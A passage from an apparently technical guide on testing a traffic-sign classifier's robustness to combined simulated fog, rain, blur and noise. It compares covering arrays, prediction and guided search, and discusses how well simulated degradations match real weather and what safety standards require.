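Accuracy doesn't always fall steadily as severity increases, either. For example, the label audit can change which signs are scored. If people can't read distant signs in (3, 2, 3, 3), the tester marks them "may abstain", and the accuracy score covers only near signs. The score could be lower in a milder combination such as (2, 1, 2, 2), where the distant signs count again. To avoid this, the tester can find the most severe combinations in which people can still read the signs in each size band, and test the band there.

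The assumption can also fail when two families change an image in opposite directions. For example, Arif and colleagues tested both darkening and overexposure on German signs. An image with strong settings of both may be closer to normal brightness than an image with only one. The running example avoids this problem because fog, rain, blur and noise all remove information.

*Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that, in models that answer questions about images, stronger degradation did more damage to answers that were right on the clean image but also moved some wrong answers towards the right one. The paper attributes the shifts towards right answers to unstable predictions, not real improvement. In a sign classifier, such lucky corrections would hide part of the damage at severe levels. Counting only the images that the classifier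 gets right when clean excludes these corrections.

### Covering arrays

A covering array of strength $t$ is a set of combinations in which every choice of levels for any $t$ families appears at least once. An array of strength 2, also called a pairwise array, includes every pair of levels from different families, such as fog 3 with blur 2. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls covering arrays the most common kind of test suite in the field.

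The running example has six pairs of families with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels each, or 96 in all. Each combination contains six of these pairs, so no array can have fewer than 96/6 = 16 combinations. The following table reaches that minimum. Each cell gives the blur and noise levels to combine with its row's fog level and its column's rain level.

| | Rain 0 | Rain 1 | Rain 2 | Rain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
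| **Fog 0** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 1 |
| **Fog 1** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 | 3, 2 | 2, 0 |
| **Fog 2** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 3 |
| **Fog 3** | 3, 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |

The cell for fog 3 and rain 0, for example, is the combination (3, 0, 3, 3). Each blur level and each noise level appears once in every row and column, and no two cells have the same pair of blur and noise levels. All 96 pairs therefore appear exactly once.

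To cover every triple of levels, the tester can take all combinations whose four levels add up to a multiple of 4. Any three levels then determine the fourth, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations. The 16-dataset array covers only 64 of the 256 triples.

The savings grow with the number of families. Adding a fifth family with four levels increases the full grid to 1,024 combinations, but 16 can still cover every pair. With six such families, 64 of the 4,096 combinations can cover every triple.

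Exclusion rules increase the size of the array. Four of the 16 combinations in the table are outside the domain: (0, 3, 3, 1), (2, 1, 3, 0), (2, 3, 1, 3) and (3, 3, 0, 2). Deleting them would leave 19 permitted pairs untested, and the smallest array that follows both rules has 20 combinations. Generators such as ACTS and PICT accept such rules and search for a small array, but they may not find the smallest.

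A pairwise array makes the cause of a failure hard to identify, because every combination in the table except the clean dataset has three or four active families. Fog 3 and blur 3 appear together only with noise 3, so a low score there could come from any of the three. The tester has to run a few extra datasets to find the cause. The array also leaves out (3, 2, 3, 3), the most severe combination in poor light. The two most severe combinations are worth adding to any array that lacks them.

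Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied the method to whole traffic scenes in *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020). They described a pedestrian crossing at a junction by ten properties, including time of day, haze, rain, road condition and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. These gave 11,520 combinations, which a rule that wet or icy roads always show reflections reduced to 9,216. PICT covered all 321 permitted pairs of values with 21 scenes and all permitted triples with 73.

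Choosing 21 scenes at random missed about 28 of the pairs on average. Choosing 50 missed about three, and choosing 100 usually missed none. In the running example, 16 random combinations would miss about a third of the 96 pairs.

The method can also build on existing tests. Gladisch and colleagues had eight scenes that covered 175 of the 321 pairs, and PICT covered the rest with 15 more. They also added road friction, a new property with four values, to a larger model of roads and lanes with 420 tests. Generating a new set from scratch still took 420 tests, while keeping the old ones, all with normal friction, required 63 new ones. A tester who adds a family after the first round of testing can also keep the existing tests and add to them.

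All of these numbers describe coverage. Gladisch and colleagues didn't measure how many of a network's failures the 21 scenes would reveal.

### Do a few factors cause most failures?

Pairwise testing relies on the finding that most faults in conventional software depend on only one or two factors. Gladisch and colleagues cite studies of spacecraft and medical software that support this. For example, if a faulty line runs only when the speed is above 100 and the wipers are on, any test with both conditions triggers the fault, whatever the other settings are.

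An image classifier has no such line; each family removes some information from the image, and the classifier fails when too little is left. In the earlier contrast calculation, a distant sign's digits stood out from the noise when poor light was combined with either fog or blur, but not with both. A classifier could therefore read the sign under every pair of families and still fail under all three.

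In their 2021 study of steering networks, Chandrasekaran and colleagues present the premise as a hypothesis for neural networks. They used ACTS to build pairwise test sets from seven types of transformation. The set for one road image had 121 tests, probably because two of the types have ten usable settings each and can also be off, which makes the minimum 11 × 11. A test counted as inconsistent if the steering angle changed by more than a set tolerance. The Autumn network was inconsistent in 29 tests and the Chauffeur network in 95.

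The researchers had removed every transformation that noticeably changed the steering by itself, so these failures came from combining transformations. But a pairwise test can apply up to seven transformations at once, just as most combinations in the 16-dataset array apply three or four. Pairwise sets therefore find failures, but two transformations may not be enough to cause them. Results also varied widely between networks. On another road image, with a tolerance of 2.5 degrees, 84% of the tests made Chauffeur inconsistent, compared with 4% for a third network, Rambo.

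*TESTNAV* uses a complete grid of four transformation families with six levels each, or 1,296 combinations, applied to small photographs. It finds 27 combinations that offer the best trade-off between a large loss of accuracy and a small change to the image. Combinations with at most two active families make up only 13% of the grid but are overrepresented among the 27. Even so, a tester who tried only these simpler combinations would have missed 6 of the 27 under one measure of image change and 16 under another.

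Researchers also disagree about whether coverage is related to a network's errors. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022), Cody, Lanus and colleagues answer critics who found no link on natural images. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits, tested it on rotated ones, and described each image by four features. At 15 degrees of rotation, accuracy was 96% on images whose pairs of features had all occurred in training and 81% on the rest. At 45 degrees, the figures were 49% and 18%.

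However, coverage no longer correlated with accuracy when the one feature that changes with rotation was left out. Coverage is informative only if the list of factors includes whatever makes the images hard to classify.

### Predicting the remaining scores

Arif and colleagues run all the simple combinations and predict the scores of the others. Their tool, TestifAI, works as follows:

1. Run the clean test set and every combination with one or two active families.
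2. Record each answer as a training example, consisting of the levels and whether the network was right.
3. Train a random forest on these examples. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each of which sorts examples by questions such as "is fog above level 2?" and estimates the share of right answers in each resulting group. TestifAI averages the estimates of 100 trees.
4. Ask the forest for the accuracy of every combination with three or more active families.

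The user can then get the average accuracy for a whole region, such as all combinations with fog above level 2 and blur at level 1.

The researchers evaluated TestifAI on five tasks: recognising handwritten digits, classifying small photographs, finding objects in driving scenes, reading German traffic signs, and judging whether two written questions mean the same thing. Each task had 216 combinations, from three families with six levels each. TestifAI ran 91 of them and predicted the results of the other 125. The researchers also ran all 216 to check the predictions.

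They report an error below 7% for aggregate accuracy, with 60 to 80% fewer images for the network to process. Skipping the 125 combinations cuts the number of images by 58%, and early stopping cuts it further on four of the five tasks. Over 90% of the individual predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured score, but that figure includes the 91 combinations the forest was trained on.

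The weakest result is in the region that matters most for safety, where all three families are at level 3 or higher. The forest had to predict all 27 combinations there, and on one task its average for the region was wrong by 10.9 percentage points. That is too inaccurate to show that a classifier meets a 95% requirement. The researchers also chose the forest's settings using some real results with three active families, which a tester following the method wouldn't have.

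The paper defines the error as the prediction minus the measured score, so a positive error is an overestimate, but the paper calls it an underestimate. The way a forest works suggests that the errors under severe degradation are mostly overestimates, which make a network look better than it is. The training examples never combine noise with both fog and blur, so no tree can learn what noise adds to the two. A forest's prediction is an average of scores from its training examples, so it can never be lower than the lowest score measured with two or fewer active families, even if three families together do far more damage.

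A simple formula doesn't have this limit. It starts from the product of the three separate effects and corrects it for the interaction in each pair:

$$R(a,b,c) \approx \frac{R(a,b)\,R(a,c)\,R(b,c)}{R(a)\,R(b)\,R(c)}.$$

The earlier interaction example had relative accuracies of 0.9 for fog, 0.8 for blur, 0.8 for noise, 0.62 for fog with blur and 0.78 for fog with noise. If blur with noise gives 0.60, the formula predicts 0.50 for all three combined, while a forest trained on these results can't predict less than 0.60. The formula can also be wrong, because it assumes that the three families have no interaction beyond the pairwise ones. A large difference between the two predictions is a good reason to test the combination.

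Arif and colleagues also warn that the method may misjudge accuracy when three or more families together have effects that don't appear in pairs, and that it doesn't apply when a degradation has no meaningful levels, as with adversarial attacks. They recommend that testers who suspect a three-way effect run some of the combinations with three active families and add the results to the training data.

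In the running example, TestifAI would run 1 + 12 + 54 = 67 datasets and predict the results for the other 189. The 67 datasets also measure every separate effect and every two-family interaction, and a pairwise array can measure neither. The tester could then run the ten combinations with the lowest predictions, plus ten chosen at random to estimate how large the prediction errors are.

### Comparing the options on a complete grid

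Finding out what a shortcut misses requires running the full grid, then comparing its results with those from only the combinations the shortcut would have selected. *M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) did this for visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. The task isn't classification, and half of the degradations affect the question's text, but the study compares several of the shortcuts on one complete grid.

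Wan and Wang degraded images in five ways, such as blur and JPEG compression, and questions in five ways, such as typing errors and changed capital letters. They paired each image degradation with each text degradation at all four strengths of both, which gave 5 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 400 combinations. They ran all of them on 1,500 questions with four models and collected 2.6 million answers, including those on clean inputs and inputs with only one degradation.

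For each model, they kept the questions it answered correctly on the clean input and under all 40 single degradations. They then looked for those it answered incorrectly under at least one of the 400 combinations. The table shows the two strongest models, both from the Qwen family. The last four rows give the share of affected questions that each method found with 25 combinations per question.

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
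|---|---|---|
| Questions that passed every single degradation | 540 | 658 |
| Of these, failed in some combination | 155 (29%) | 170 (26%) |
| Found by random choice | 43% | 44% |
| Found by pairwise covering arrays | 53% | 57% |
| Found by most severe first | 65% | 68% |
| Found by an order learned from other models | 80% | 80% |

Testing the most severe combinations first beat the covering arrays, including the best of the 64 arrays that Wan and Wang tried for each model. A covering array spreads its tests evenly over the grid, but the failures were concentrated in parts of it.

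Testing only the most severe combinations missed many failures. A question that passed all 25 pairings of the strongest image and text settings still had a 14% chance of failing elsewhere in the grid for Qwen2.5-VL, and an 11% chance for Qwen3-VL. Many of these failures occurred at settings only one step milder. For Qwen2.5-VL, combining the strongest image setting with the second-strongest text setting revealed more than half of the failing questions that the most severe pairings had missed.

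Some of the "milder" failures may come from an unlucky random draw rather than the strength, because the study used a new draw for each level. A typing error could fall in a different word at level 3 than at level 4, and an image could get brighter at one level and darker at the next. The running example keeps each image's random pattern the same at every level, so testing the most severe settings should miss fewer failures there.

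The study also counts questions answered wrongly in at least one test, a much stricter measure than average accuracy. Fewer than 0.6% of the Qwen models' answers in the combined tests were wrong on these questions. These errors would be a serious problem for a tester who needs each sign to be readable in all conditions, but not for one who needs only 95% accuracy in every combination.

The best method requires earlier test results. Wan and Wang counted how often the other three models failed at each combination, then tested the new model on different images, starting with the combinations that had caused the most failures. With ten combinations per question, this found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% when testing the most severe combinations first. By 200 combinations, the methods performed nearly equally.

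Collecting the results of the other three models from scratch would take 327,000 to 420,000 queries, compared with 10,000 to 13,000 for testing a new model on 300 questions. The method therefore makes sense when the full results already exist. For the sign classifier, the team could run all 256 datasets once, then test each retrained version first on the 25 combinations where earlier versions failed most. A new version could have a new weakness, so the final test still needs to cover the whole domain.

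### Guided search

A guided search uses the results so far to decide which combination to test next. An early example is DeepTest, a tool from 2018 that combined image transformations to test steering networks. Its search aimed for high neuron coverage, the share of a network's artificial neurons that at least one test image activates. *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues) points out that this search doesn't ensure valid images, so a failure may involve an image that no camera would record.

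Neuron coverage is also an unreliable guide to failures. In *TESTNAV*'s experiments on photographs, one search based on neuron coverage found only half of the 27 target combinations, and the best one found 90% or 99%, depending on how the researchers measured changes to the image.

*TESTNAV* uses an evolutionary algorithm. It starts with 110 random combinations and keeps those that reduce accuracy most for a given change to the image. It then mixes and slightly alters their levels to produce new combinations, and repeats the process. Across four tasks with images, text and computer code, it needed to test between 36% and 89% of the grid to find every target. For a grid of 256 datasets, that would be between 92 and 229 datasets, though it finds many targets well before the last one. On two of the four tasks, a simpler evolutionary search with a single combined score found the targets sooner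 on average.

*Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) used the same algorithm to find the smallest changes that altered a model's description of underwater images. The algorithm outperformed random search overall, but random search did better on several images for one of the two models. A tester should therefore always run a random search of equal length for comparison.

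A search can also work without the fixed levels. Wang, Lu and Cheng (2026) present RealBoundary in *Robustness Assessment for Image Classification Systems to Combined Common Corruptions*. It varies the intensities of several families to find where a classifier's prediction changes, and reports the shortest and average distances from the clean image to that boundary. Combined degradations changed the prediction with less overall loss of image quality than single ones did, and images the classifier was more confident about could be degraded further before the prediction changed.

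They also found that the boundary had a similar shape for different images under the same degradation. If this holds for traffic signs, a search on a few dozen images could show where accuracy drops between two levels, and the tester could add a level there.

Guided search is good for finding failures to fix, but its results are hard to use in an acceptance test. It looks for bad combinations, so the average score on the combinations it tests underestimates the classifier's performance across the full grid. It also tests different combinations for each classifier, which makes two versions hard to compare. If the search finds no failures, the classifier may be robust or the search may have missed them.

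### Using fewer images in each combination

The other way to save time is to test every combination on fewer images. TestifAI does this with early stopping. It processes images in batches of 100, calculates the accuracy on each batch, and stops when the last three changes in accuracy between batches are all below 0.005.

This rule is flawed because accuracy in a batch of 100 moves in steps of 0.01, so a change below 0.005 means no change at all. As written, the published pseudocode stops when several batches in a row have the same number of right answers. That can happen by chance after 400 images, when the margin of error at 95% accuracy is still about 2 points, or it may not happen before the images run out.

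For a safety test, it's better to stop testing a dataset once the result is clear. The tester can choose a few sample sizes in advance, check the accuracy on each dataset at those sizes, and stop once the confidence interval lies entirely below the required accuracy. Each extra check adds a chance of stopping by mistake, so every check needs a higher confidence level, such as 99% instead of 95% when there are up to five checks.

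The thirty German images of each physical sign are so alike that dropping most of them gives a large saving with little loss of precision. The next table shows the effect on the full grid, again with a correlation of 0.3 between images of the same sign. The last column also includes the earlier correction for 192 combinations.

| Images per sign | Images per dataset | Total classifications | Margin at 95% accuracy | Score needed to show 95% |
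|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12,630 | 3,233,280 | ±1.2 points | 96.8% |
| 3 | 1,263 | 323,328 | ±1.5 points | 97.2% |
| 1 | 421 | 107,776 | ±2.1 points | 97.7% |

With one image per sign, the full grid tests all 256 combinations and requires fewer classifications than a pairwise array of 16 full datasets, which needs 202,080. Three images per sign are better because they can include a distant, a middle and a near view, which fog and blur affect differently.

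After this first pass, the tester can run the remaining images only on combinations where they could change the decision. A combination that scores 80% on 421 images has a 99% interval of about 75% to 85%, so it has clearly failed. One that scores 96% needs the full dataset.

Using fewer images reduces the chance of finding rare errors. If the classifier misreads a stop sign at only one of the thirty distances, the tester will probably miss the error. The tester should therefore keep every image of the signs that are most dangerous to misread.

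The saving also depends on most of the cost coming from individual images. If each combination needs its own simulated drive, or a camera crew waiting for the right weather, the number of combinations determines the cost. The saving then disappears, and covering arrays become much more attractive.

### Choosing a method

Whichever method the tester uses, the record should list the combinations that were run, those with predicted scores and those left out. The following table shows how many full datasets of 12,630 images each method requires in the running example.

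| Purpose | Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check during development | The two most severe combinations | 2 | Doesn't show where failures begin |
| Each combination needs its own drive or recording | Pairwise array that follows the rules, plus the two most severe if missing | 20 to 22 | Can miss failures that need three families |
| Retesting a new version | The 25 combinations where earlier versions failed most | 25, after one full grid | Can miss new weaknesses |
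| Mapping separate effects and pairs | All combinations with up to two active families, with predictions for the rest | 67, plus about 20 checks | Predictions are least reliable in severe conditions |
| Finding failures to fix | Guided search, with a random search for comparison | As many as the budget allows | Finding nothing proves little |
| Acceptance test on a small budget | Full grid with three images per sign | About 26 | Can miss rare errors |
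| Acceptance test | Full grid with all images | 256 | Cost |

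## What a passed test shows about real conditions

If the sign classifier passes the full grid, its makers can say with 95% confidence that this version correctly labels at least 95% of "must classify" images in each of the 192 combinations. The claim covers signs like the 421 in the test set, degraded by these four programs at these levels.

The test measures how well the vehicle reads signs in simulated fog. The result applies to real fog only if a classifier scores about the same in simulated fog as in real fog of the same visibility. Researchers have compared the two, with mixed results.

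### Scores on simulated and real images

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) made an early comparison of accuracy losses on synthetic and natural images in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*. They used their overlap score to sort 40 synthetic degradations into six categories, such as blurs, colour distortions and changes in lighting. They then built thousands of benchmarks from different mixtures, measured how much accuracy 21 networks lost on each, and correlated those losses with the same networks' losses on five sets of natural images. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of losses rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

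Benchmarks correlated better with the natural sets when their degradations were more varied. For benchmarks of six degradations, the average correlation was 0.67 when they covered two categories and 0.72 when they covered all six categories. With three degradations from each category, the correlation was 0.75, compared with 0.70 at best for the existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P. The five natural sets contained images such as sketches, artistic renditions and objects seen from odd angles, but none focused on bad weather. The study therefore supports testing varied families of degradations but provides little evidence about fog.

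*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of synthetic corruptions with those of real weather. The researchers tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on images from ordinary weather. They ran the networks on the 15 ImageNet-C corruption families at the middle severity and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness.

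| Simulated | Real | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 families | All of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that synthetic degradations are a reliable way to compare networks is reasonable for the overall average, but much less so for fog. The correlation for fog is 0.35, so scores in simulated fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. Even simulated frost, a semi-transparent picture of frost pasted over the image, predicted performance in real fog better. One likely reason is that ImageNet-C's fog ignores distance. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to test depth-based degradations, which may do better. ImageNet-C's brightness filter is also a poor substitute for night, because it makes images lighter.

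Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real scores wouldn't justify a pass mark. If every network scored 15 points lower in real fog than in simulated fog, the correlation would be 1, but a classifier that passed with 97% would score 82% in real fog.

The ranking of two networks can even depend on which filters simulate the degradation. In *Failure or Drift?*, Thomas, Agnihotri and Keuper (2026) tested programs that work out a camera's path from its video, two of which, DPVO and DROID-SLAM, use neural networks. DPVO had the smaller error in 30 of 43 settings with simple image filters, but DROID-SLAM had the smaller error in all 33 settings with filters that use depth or scene structure.

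Thomas and colleagues then compared results under combined filters with results from real drives. DROID-SLAM's error was 18.0 m smaller than DPVO's in simulated rain with altered contrast, and 16.4 m smaller on a real rainy drive. DROID-SLAM also did better in simulated fog with altered contrast and on a real winter morning. For evening light, DROID-SLAM's error was 5.5 m smaller in simulation, but DPVO's was 10.9 m smaller on the real drive. The simulations therefore correctly predicted the better program in two of three conditions. This is weak evidence, because coin tosses would get at least two of three right half the time, and each condition had only one real drive, on a different route from the simulated one.

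A fog chamber allows a closer comparison. In *Qualification of the PAVIN Fog and Rain Platform and Its Digital Twin*, Segonne and Duthon (2023) filmed 100 pedestrians crossing an indoor street scene in Clermont-Ferrand, first in clear air and then in artificial fog with a visibility of about 23 m. They used the standard formula and measured distances to add simulated fog to the clear images, then ran the same pedestrian detector on both sets of foggy images.

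The detector scored between 6% and 13% lower in the simulated fog, depending on what the pedestrians were carrying and how the program set the visibility. (The paper's abstract puts the difference at under 10%.) The simulated fog also looked thicker, which Segonne and Duthon attribute to a poor estimate of the fog's brightness. This kind of error makes a pass more convincing, because the real fog was easier for the detector. But the result comes from one detector, one scene and fog much denser than the example's limit of 100 m, so a tester can't assume that another simulator's fog will also be harder than real fog.

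### What the simulators leave out

Programs that add rain to images often leave out wet surfaces, as the one by Tremblay and colleagues does. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (Tijink, Tolstobrov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that puddles and cloud cover harm street-scene labelling more than streaks do. Its program adds reflections, puddles, fog and streaks, in that order, using estimates of depth and ground position. Puddles matter less in the running example because a tightly cropped image of a sign shows no road. Water on the sign itself matters more, and none of the four families includes it.

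A program that dims a daytime photograph and adds grey also leaves out the effects of headlights. Most traffic signs are made to reflect headlights back towards the driver, so at dusk a real sign can be much brighter than its surroundings. In fog, headlights also light up the droplets in front of the car.

The standard fog formula is a simplification. *SynFog* (2024) compares synthetic images with photographs of a colour chart in a fog chamber, where fog density was measured by how much of a laser's power got through. As the fog thickened, images from a fuller simulation of light and camera followed the trend in the photographs, but images made with the standard formula didn't. *SWEET* (Ben-Daoued, Duthon and Bernardin, 2023) also found that contrast differed between simple fog models and ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through the fog.

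Combining filters adds a further error. NRTK's *Validation and Trust* warns that filters applied one after another may not match effects that occur at the same time. Putting the filters in the right order helps, but a real camera also reacts to the weather. Bright fog can make it shorten its exposure, which changes both the blur and the noise. In the grid, the fog level does not affect the exposure.

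The test also uses images cropped in clear conditions, where the sign has already been found. On the road, separate software first has to find the sign in a foggy frame, and it may miss the sign or cut off part of it. Drivers and traffic also affect the image. A driver may slow down in fog, which reduces blur, and a lorry ahead may throw up spray that rainfall figures don't include.

Single images can't show how errors develop over time. Suppose a car's classifier misreads 5% of images and the car sees each sign in five frames. If the errors were independent, the classifier would misread all five frames for about one sign in three million. But fog or a drop on the lens can affect every frame, so the true rate could be anywhere between that and 5%. Small errors can also accumulate in programs that build on earlier frames. Under the depth-based and combined filters, the two neural trackers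 that Thomas and colleagues tested kept reporting a position even when their error exceeded 100 m.

Finally, as cameras age, lenses get scratched, mounts loosen, and focus can shift. The example excluded defocus because the lens has a fixed focus. This is a fair assumption for a new camera, but it needs checking for one that has spent five years behind a windscreen.

### Training on the same simulator

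If developers train a classifier on images made with the same programs the tester uses, it can learn what simulated fog looks like without getting better at reading signs in real fog.

Mohamed and Huang found that detectors trained with simulated fog did better on simulated fog than detectors trained only on clear images. They then tested three of them on 1,140 real foggy images, without further training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the detector trained on clear images scored 0.065, and the two trained with simulated fog scored 0.063 and 0.059. All three scores are very low, partly because the roads and cameras were also new to the detectors. Still, the advantage from training with simulated fog didn't carry over to the real images.

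In 440 side-by-side comparisons, people judged Mohamed and Huang's simulated fog more realistic than an older simulator's 93% of the time. But detectors trained on either kind of simulated fog and then on real fog had statistically similar scores. Asking people how real simulated fog looks is therefore a poor way to check its usefulness for testing.

The same thing can happen with camera effects. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and photographed them at many combinations of light, sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. They then trained copies of a ResNet-50 in different ways and tested them on ImageNet-C and on these photographs.

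| Training images | ImageNet-C | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic digital changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and heavy digital changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| The same, with half the images replaced by real photographs | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The heavy digital changes raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by almost six points, but accuracy on the photographs fell by 1.3 points. That fall is small enough that another training run might not repeat it. Someone who saw only the ImageNet-C scores would have concluded that the network had become much more robust.

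Real images are hard to replace in training too. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* reports an average precision of 39.1% on ACDC's bad-weather images for an object detector trained on real bad weather, and 33.9% for one trained on the best synthetic training set. Some of that gap comes from the extra scenes in the real set, so unrealistic weather doesn't explain all of it.

The tester can reduce the problem by keeping the test programs away from the developers. If the developers train with one fog program, the tester should use another, preferably one written independently. A large drop in performance from the first program to the second at the same visibility suggests that the classifier has learned the quirks of the first. However, if both programs use the standard formula, they will have the same errors, so real images are still necessary.

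### Checking the simulators with real images

Public datasets are of limited use for comparing the test grid with real conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving, a well-known dataset of real images, contains only 101 images. Real datasets also usually lack visibility records, according to *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026), so the tester cannot match their images to levels in the grid. The tester therefore has to take some photographs while measuring the conditions.

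**Fog.** The Clermont-Ferrand chamber is 30 m long. *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving* (2019) describes how it can produce fog with small or large droplets, vary the visibility continuously and measure it live. It is too short for a sign 40 m away, but the tester can scale the scene down. What determines the contrast is $\beta d$, the fog coefficient times the distance. At 40 m in a visibility of 100 m, this is 0.03 × 40 = 1.2. A sign 18 m away has the same value if the visibility is

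$$V = \frac{\ln 20 \times 18}{1.2} \approx 45 \text{ m}.$$

Shrinking the sign from 0.6 m to 0.27 m keeps it 15 pixels wide in the example camera's image. The check then takes four steps:

1. Photograph each sign from the same position in clear air and in fog, and record the visibility for every image.
2. Add simulated fog to the clear photograph at the recorded visibility.
3. Compare the contrast between the digits and the background in the real and simulated images.
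4. Run the classifier on both and count the signs on which the results differ.

Suppose there are 100 signs. The classifier reads 85 correctly in both kinds of fog, 9 only in the simulated fog, 2 only in the real fog and 4 in neither. It scores 94% in simulated fog and 87% in real fog, so the simulator appears too easy by 7 points. The 95% margin on that difference is

$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{9 + 2 - 7^2/100}}{100} \approx 0.064,$$

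or about 6 points. A hundred signs are enough to reveal a large error in the simulator. Measuring the error to within 2 points would take about 1,000.

If step 3 shows that the simulated contrast is too high, the tester should correct the program and rebuild the foggy datasets. If the contrast matches but the scores don't, the program is missing something else, such as uneven fog or glare. The tester can then look for the simulated visibility that gives the same score as real fog at 100 m, and use it as the upper limit until someone finds the cause. The tester should check this visibility with a second network, since it may suit only the first. Because of the *SynFog* result, the tester should also repeat the comparison at two or more fog densities.

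Segonne and Duthon's data suggest that such a test needs steady visibility and many different subjects. They set the visibility to 23 m, but it drifted between 19 and 26 m. Scores at 22 to 26 m stayed within 8% of the score at 23 m, but those at 19 to 21 m differed by up to 15%. Variety mattered more than the number of frames. One frame per second was enough, but they needed at least 15 different pedestrians to keep the variation in the score below 10%. For signs, that means photographing many different signs a few times each.

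**Blur and noise** can be tested without a chamber. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes *ImageNet-ES-Diverse*, a follow-up to the work by Baek and colleagues that uses printed pictures under six lighting settings. The tester can do the same with printed signs, dimming the lamps to the darkest level the makers allow. Rotating the camera on a turntable at 15 degrees per second, with an exposure of 20 milliseconds, should produce the 5 pixels of blur calculated earlier. To test for wear, the tester can compare a few cameras taken from vehicles in service with a new one.

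A tester can photograph signs in real rain beside a rain gauge or under a sprinkler in a chamber. Either method gives the rainfall for each photograph and wets the sign as rain would on the road. A tester who has only unlabelled rainy images can use a weaker check described in *CrowdCC*. It takes two measurements of an image's appearance that distinguish rain from clear weather, and keeps each simulated level between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values in real rain. *CrowdCC* notes that this doesn't show whether a program that does better than another in simulated rain would also do better in real weather.

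Automated judgements of realism need a baseline from real images. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), a panel of AI models accepted 93.3% of real rainy images as rainy, and the same share of images to which one generative model had added rain. The panel's rejection of the other 6.7% of simulated images therefore isn't evidence of a flaw in the simulated rain. Measures of image similarity also can't replace running the classifier. Among the fog-removal programs tested in *FogDrive*, the one whose output had the lowest structural similarity to the clear image led to the best or joint-best vehicle detection at every fog density.

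Checking all 192 combinations would defeat the purpose of simulating them, so the tester should pick a few, including the most severe. The fog chamber produces fog, blur and noise at once, as in (3, 0, 3, 3), when the lamps are dimmed and the turntable is running. If the simulator is accurate for each family alone but not for all three together, the error comes from how the program combines them.

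Video recorded while driving towards a sign in measured conditions shows whether the system finds the sign, how many frames in a row it misreads, and whether it corrects the error in time for the vehicle to stop.

### What standards and regulators ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when a road vehicle's system works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, such as when fog blocks a camera's view. Developers who follow it identify conditions that could trigger a hazard, test the known ones, and look for unknown ones. A grid is suited to testing the known conditions. It can reveal an unexpected interaction between fog and blur, but will miss a problem with spray unless spray is included.

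ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a publicly available specification rather than a full standard. It covers safety requirements for AI in road vehicles, the data used to develop and test that AI, and the argument that it is safe. Neither document sets a required accuracy in fog or prescribes a grid of simulated images, so the makers have to justify their own criterion.

More specific test standards can cover only a few conditions. Segonne and Duthon describe a draft standard for testing automatic emergency braking, ISO/DIS 22733-2, that used one certified dummy on a fixed route in clear weather. Passing such a test wouldn't show how the system performs in fog or with different pedestrians.

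Guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator, requires developers to state which unusual conditions they include and which they exclude. In 2024, Belcaid and colleagues classed a green drone against grass as an edge case for their drone detector, which training and testing must cover. They classed a distant aeroplane that looks like a drone as an outlier, which the makers can keep rare by not installing the system near airports. The sign classifier's rules for excluding combinations work similarly and must also match how people use the system.

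Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages. Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to road vehicles, but the European Commission has to take these requirements into account when it writes rules for vehicle approval. A grid with a published accuracy for each combination of transformations is useful evidence of robustness, but Article 15 doesn't specify that it is sufficient.

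### The grid in a safety argument

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The grid supports the claim that the classifier can tolerate degraded images across its operating domain. For that to mean that the vehicle handles signs safely, the makers also have to support several other claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Simulated conditions are at least as hard as real ones | Paired photographs at measured intensities |
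| The levels cover the conditions on the vehicle's routes | Weather and light records, exposure logs |
| The system finds signs in bad weather and crops them properly | Tests on whole frames and video |
| Conditions outside the four families don't cause dangerous errors | Road trials and separate tests of glare, spray, dirt and worn cameras |
| The vehicle responds safely when it leaves the domain | Tests of the handover to the driver |
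| The results remain valid after release | Reports of misread signs, repeat tests after updates |

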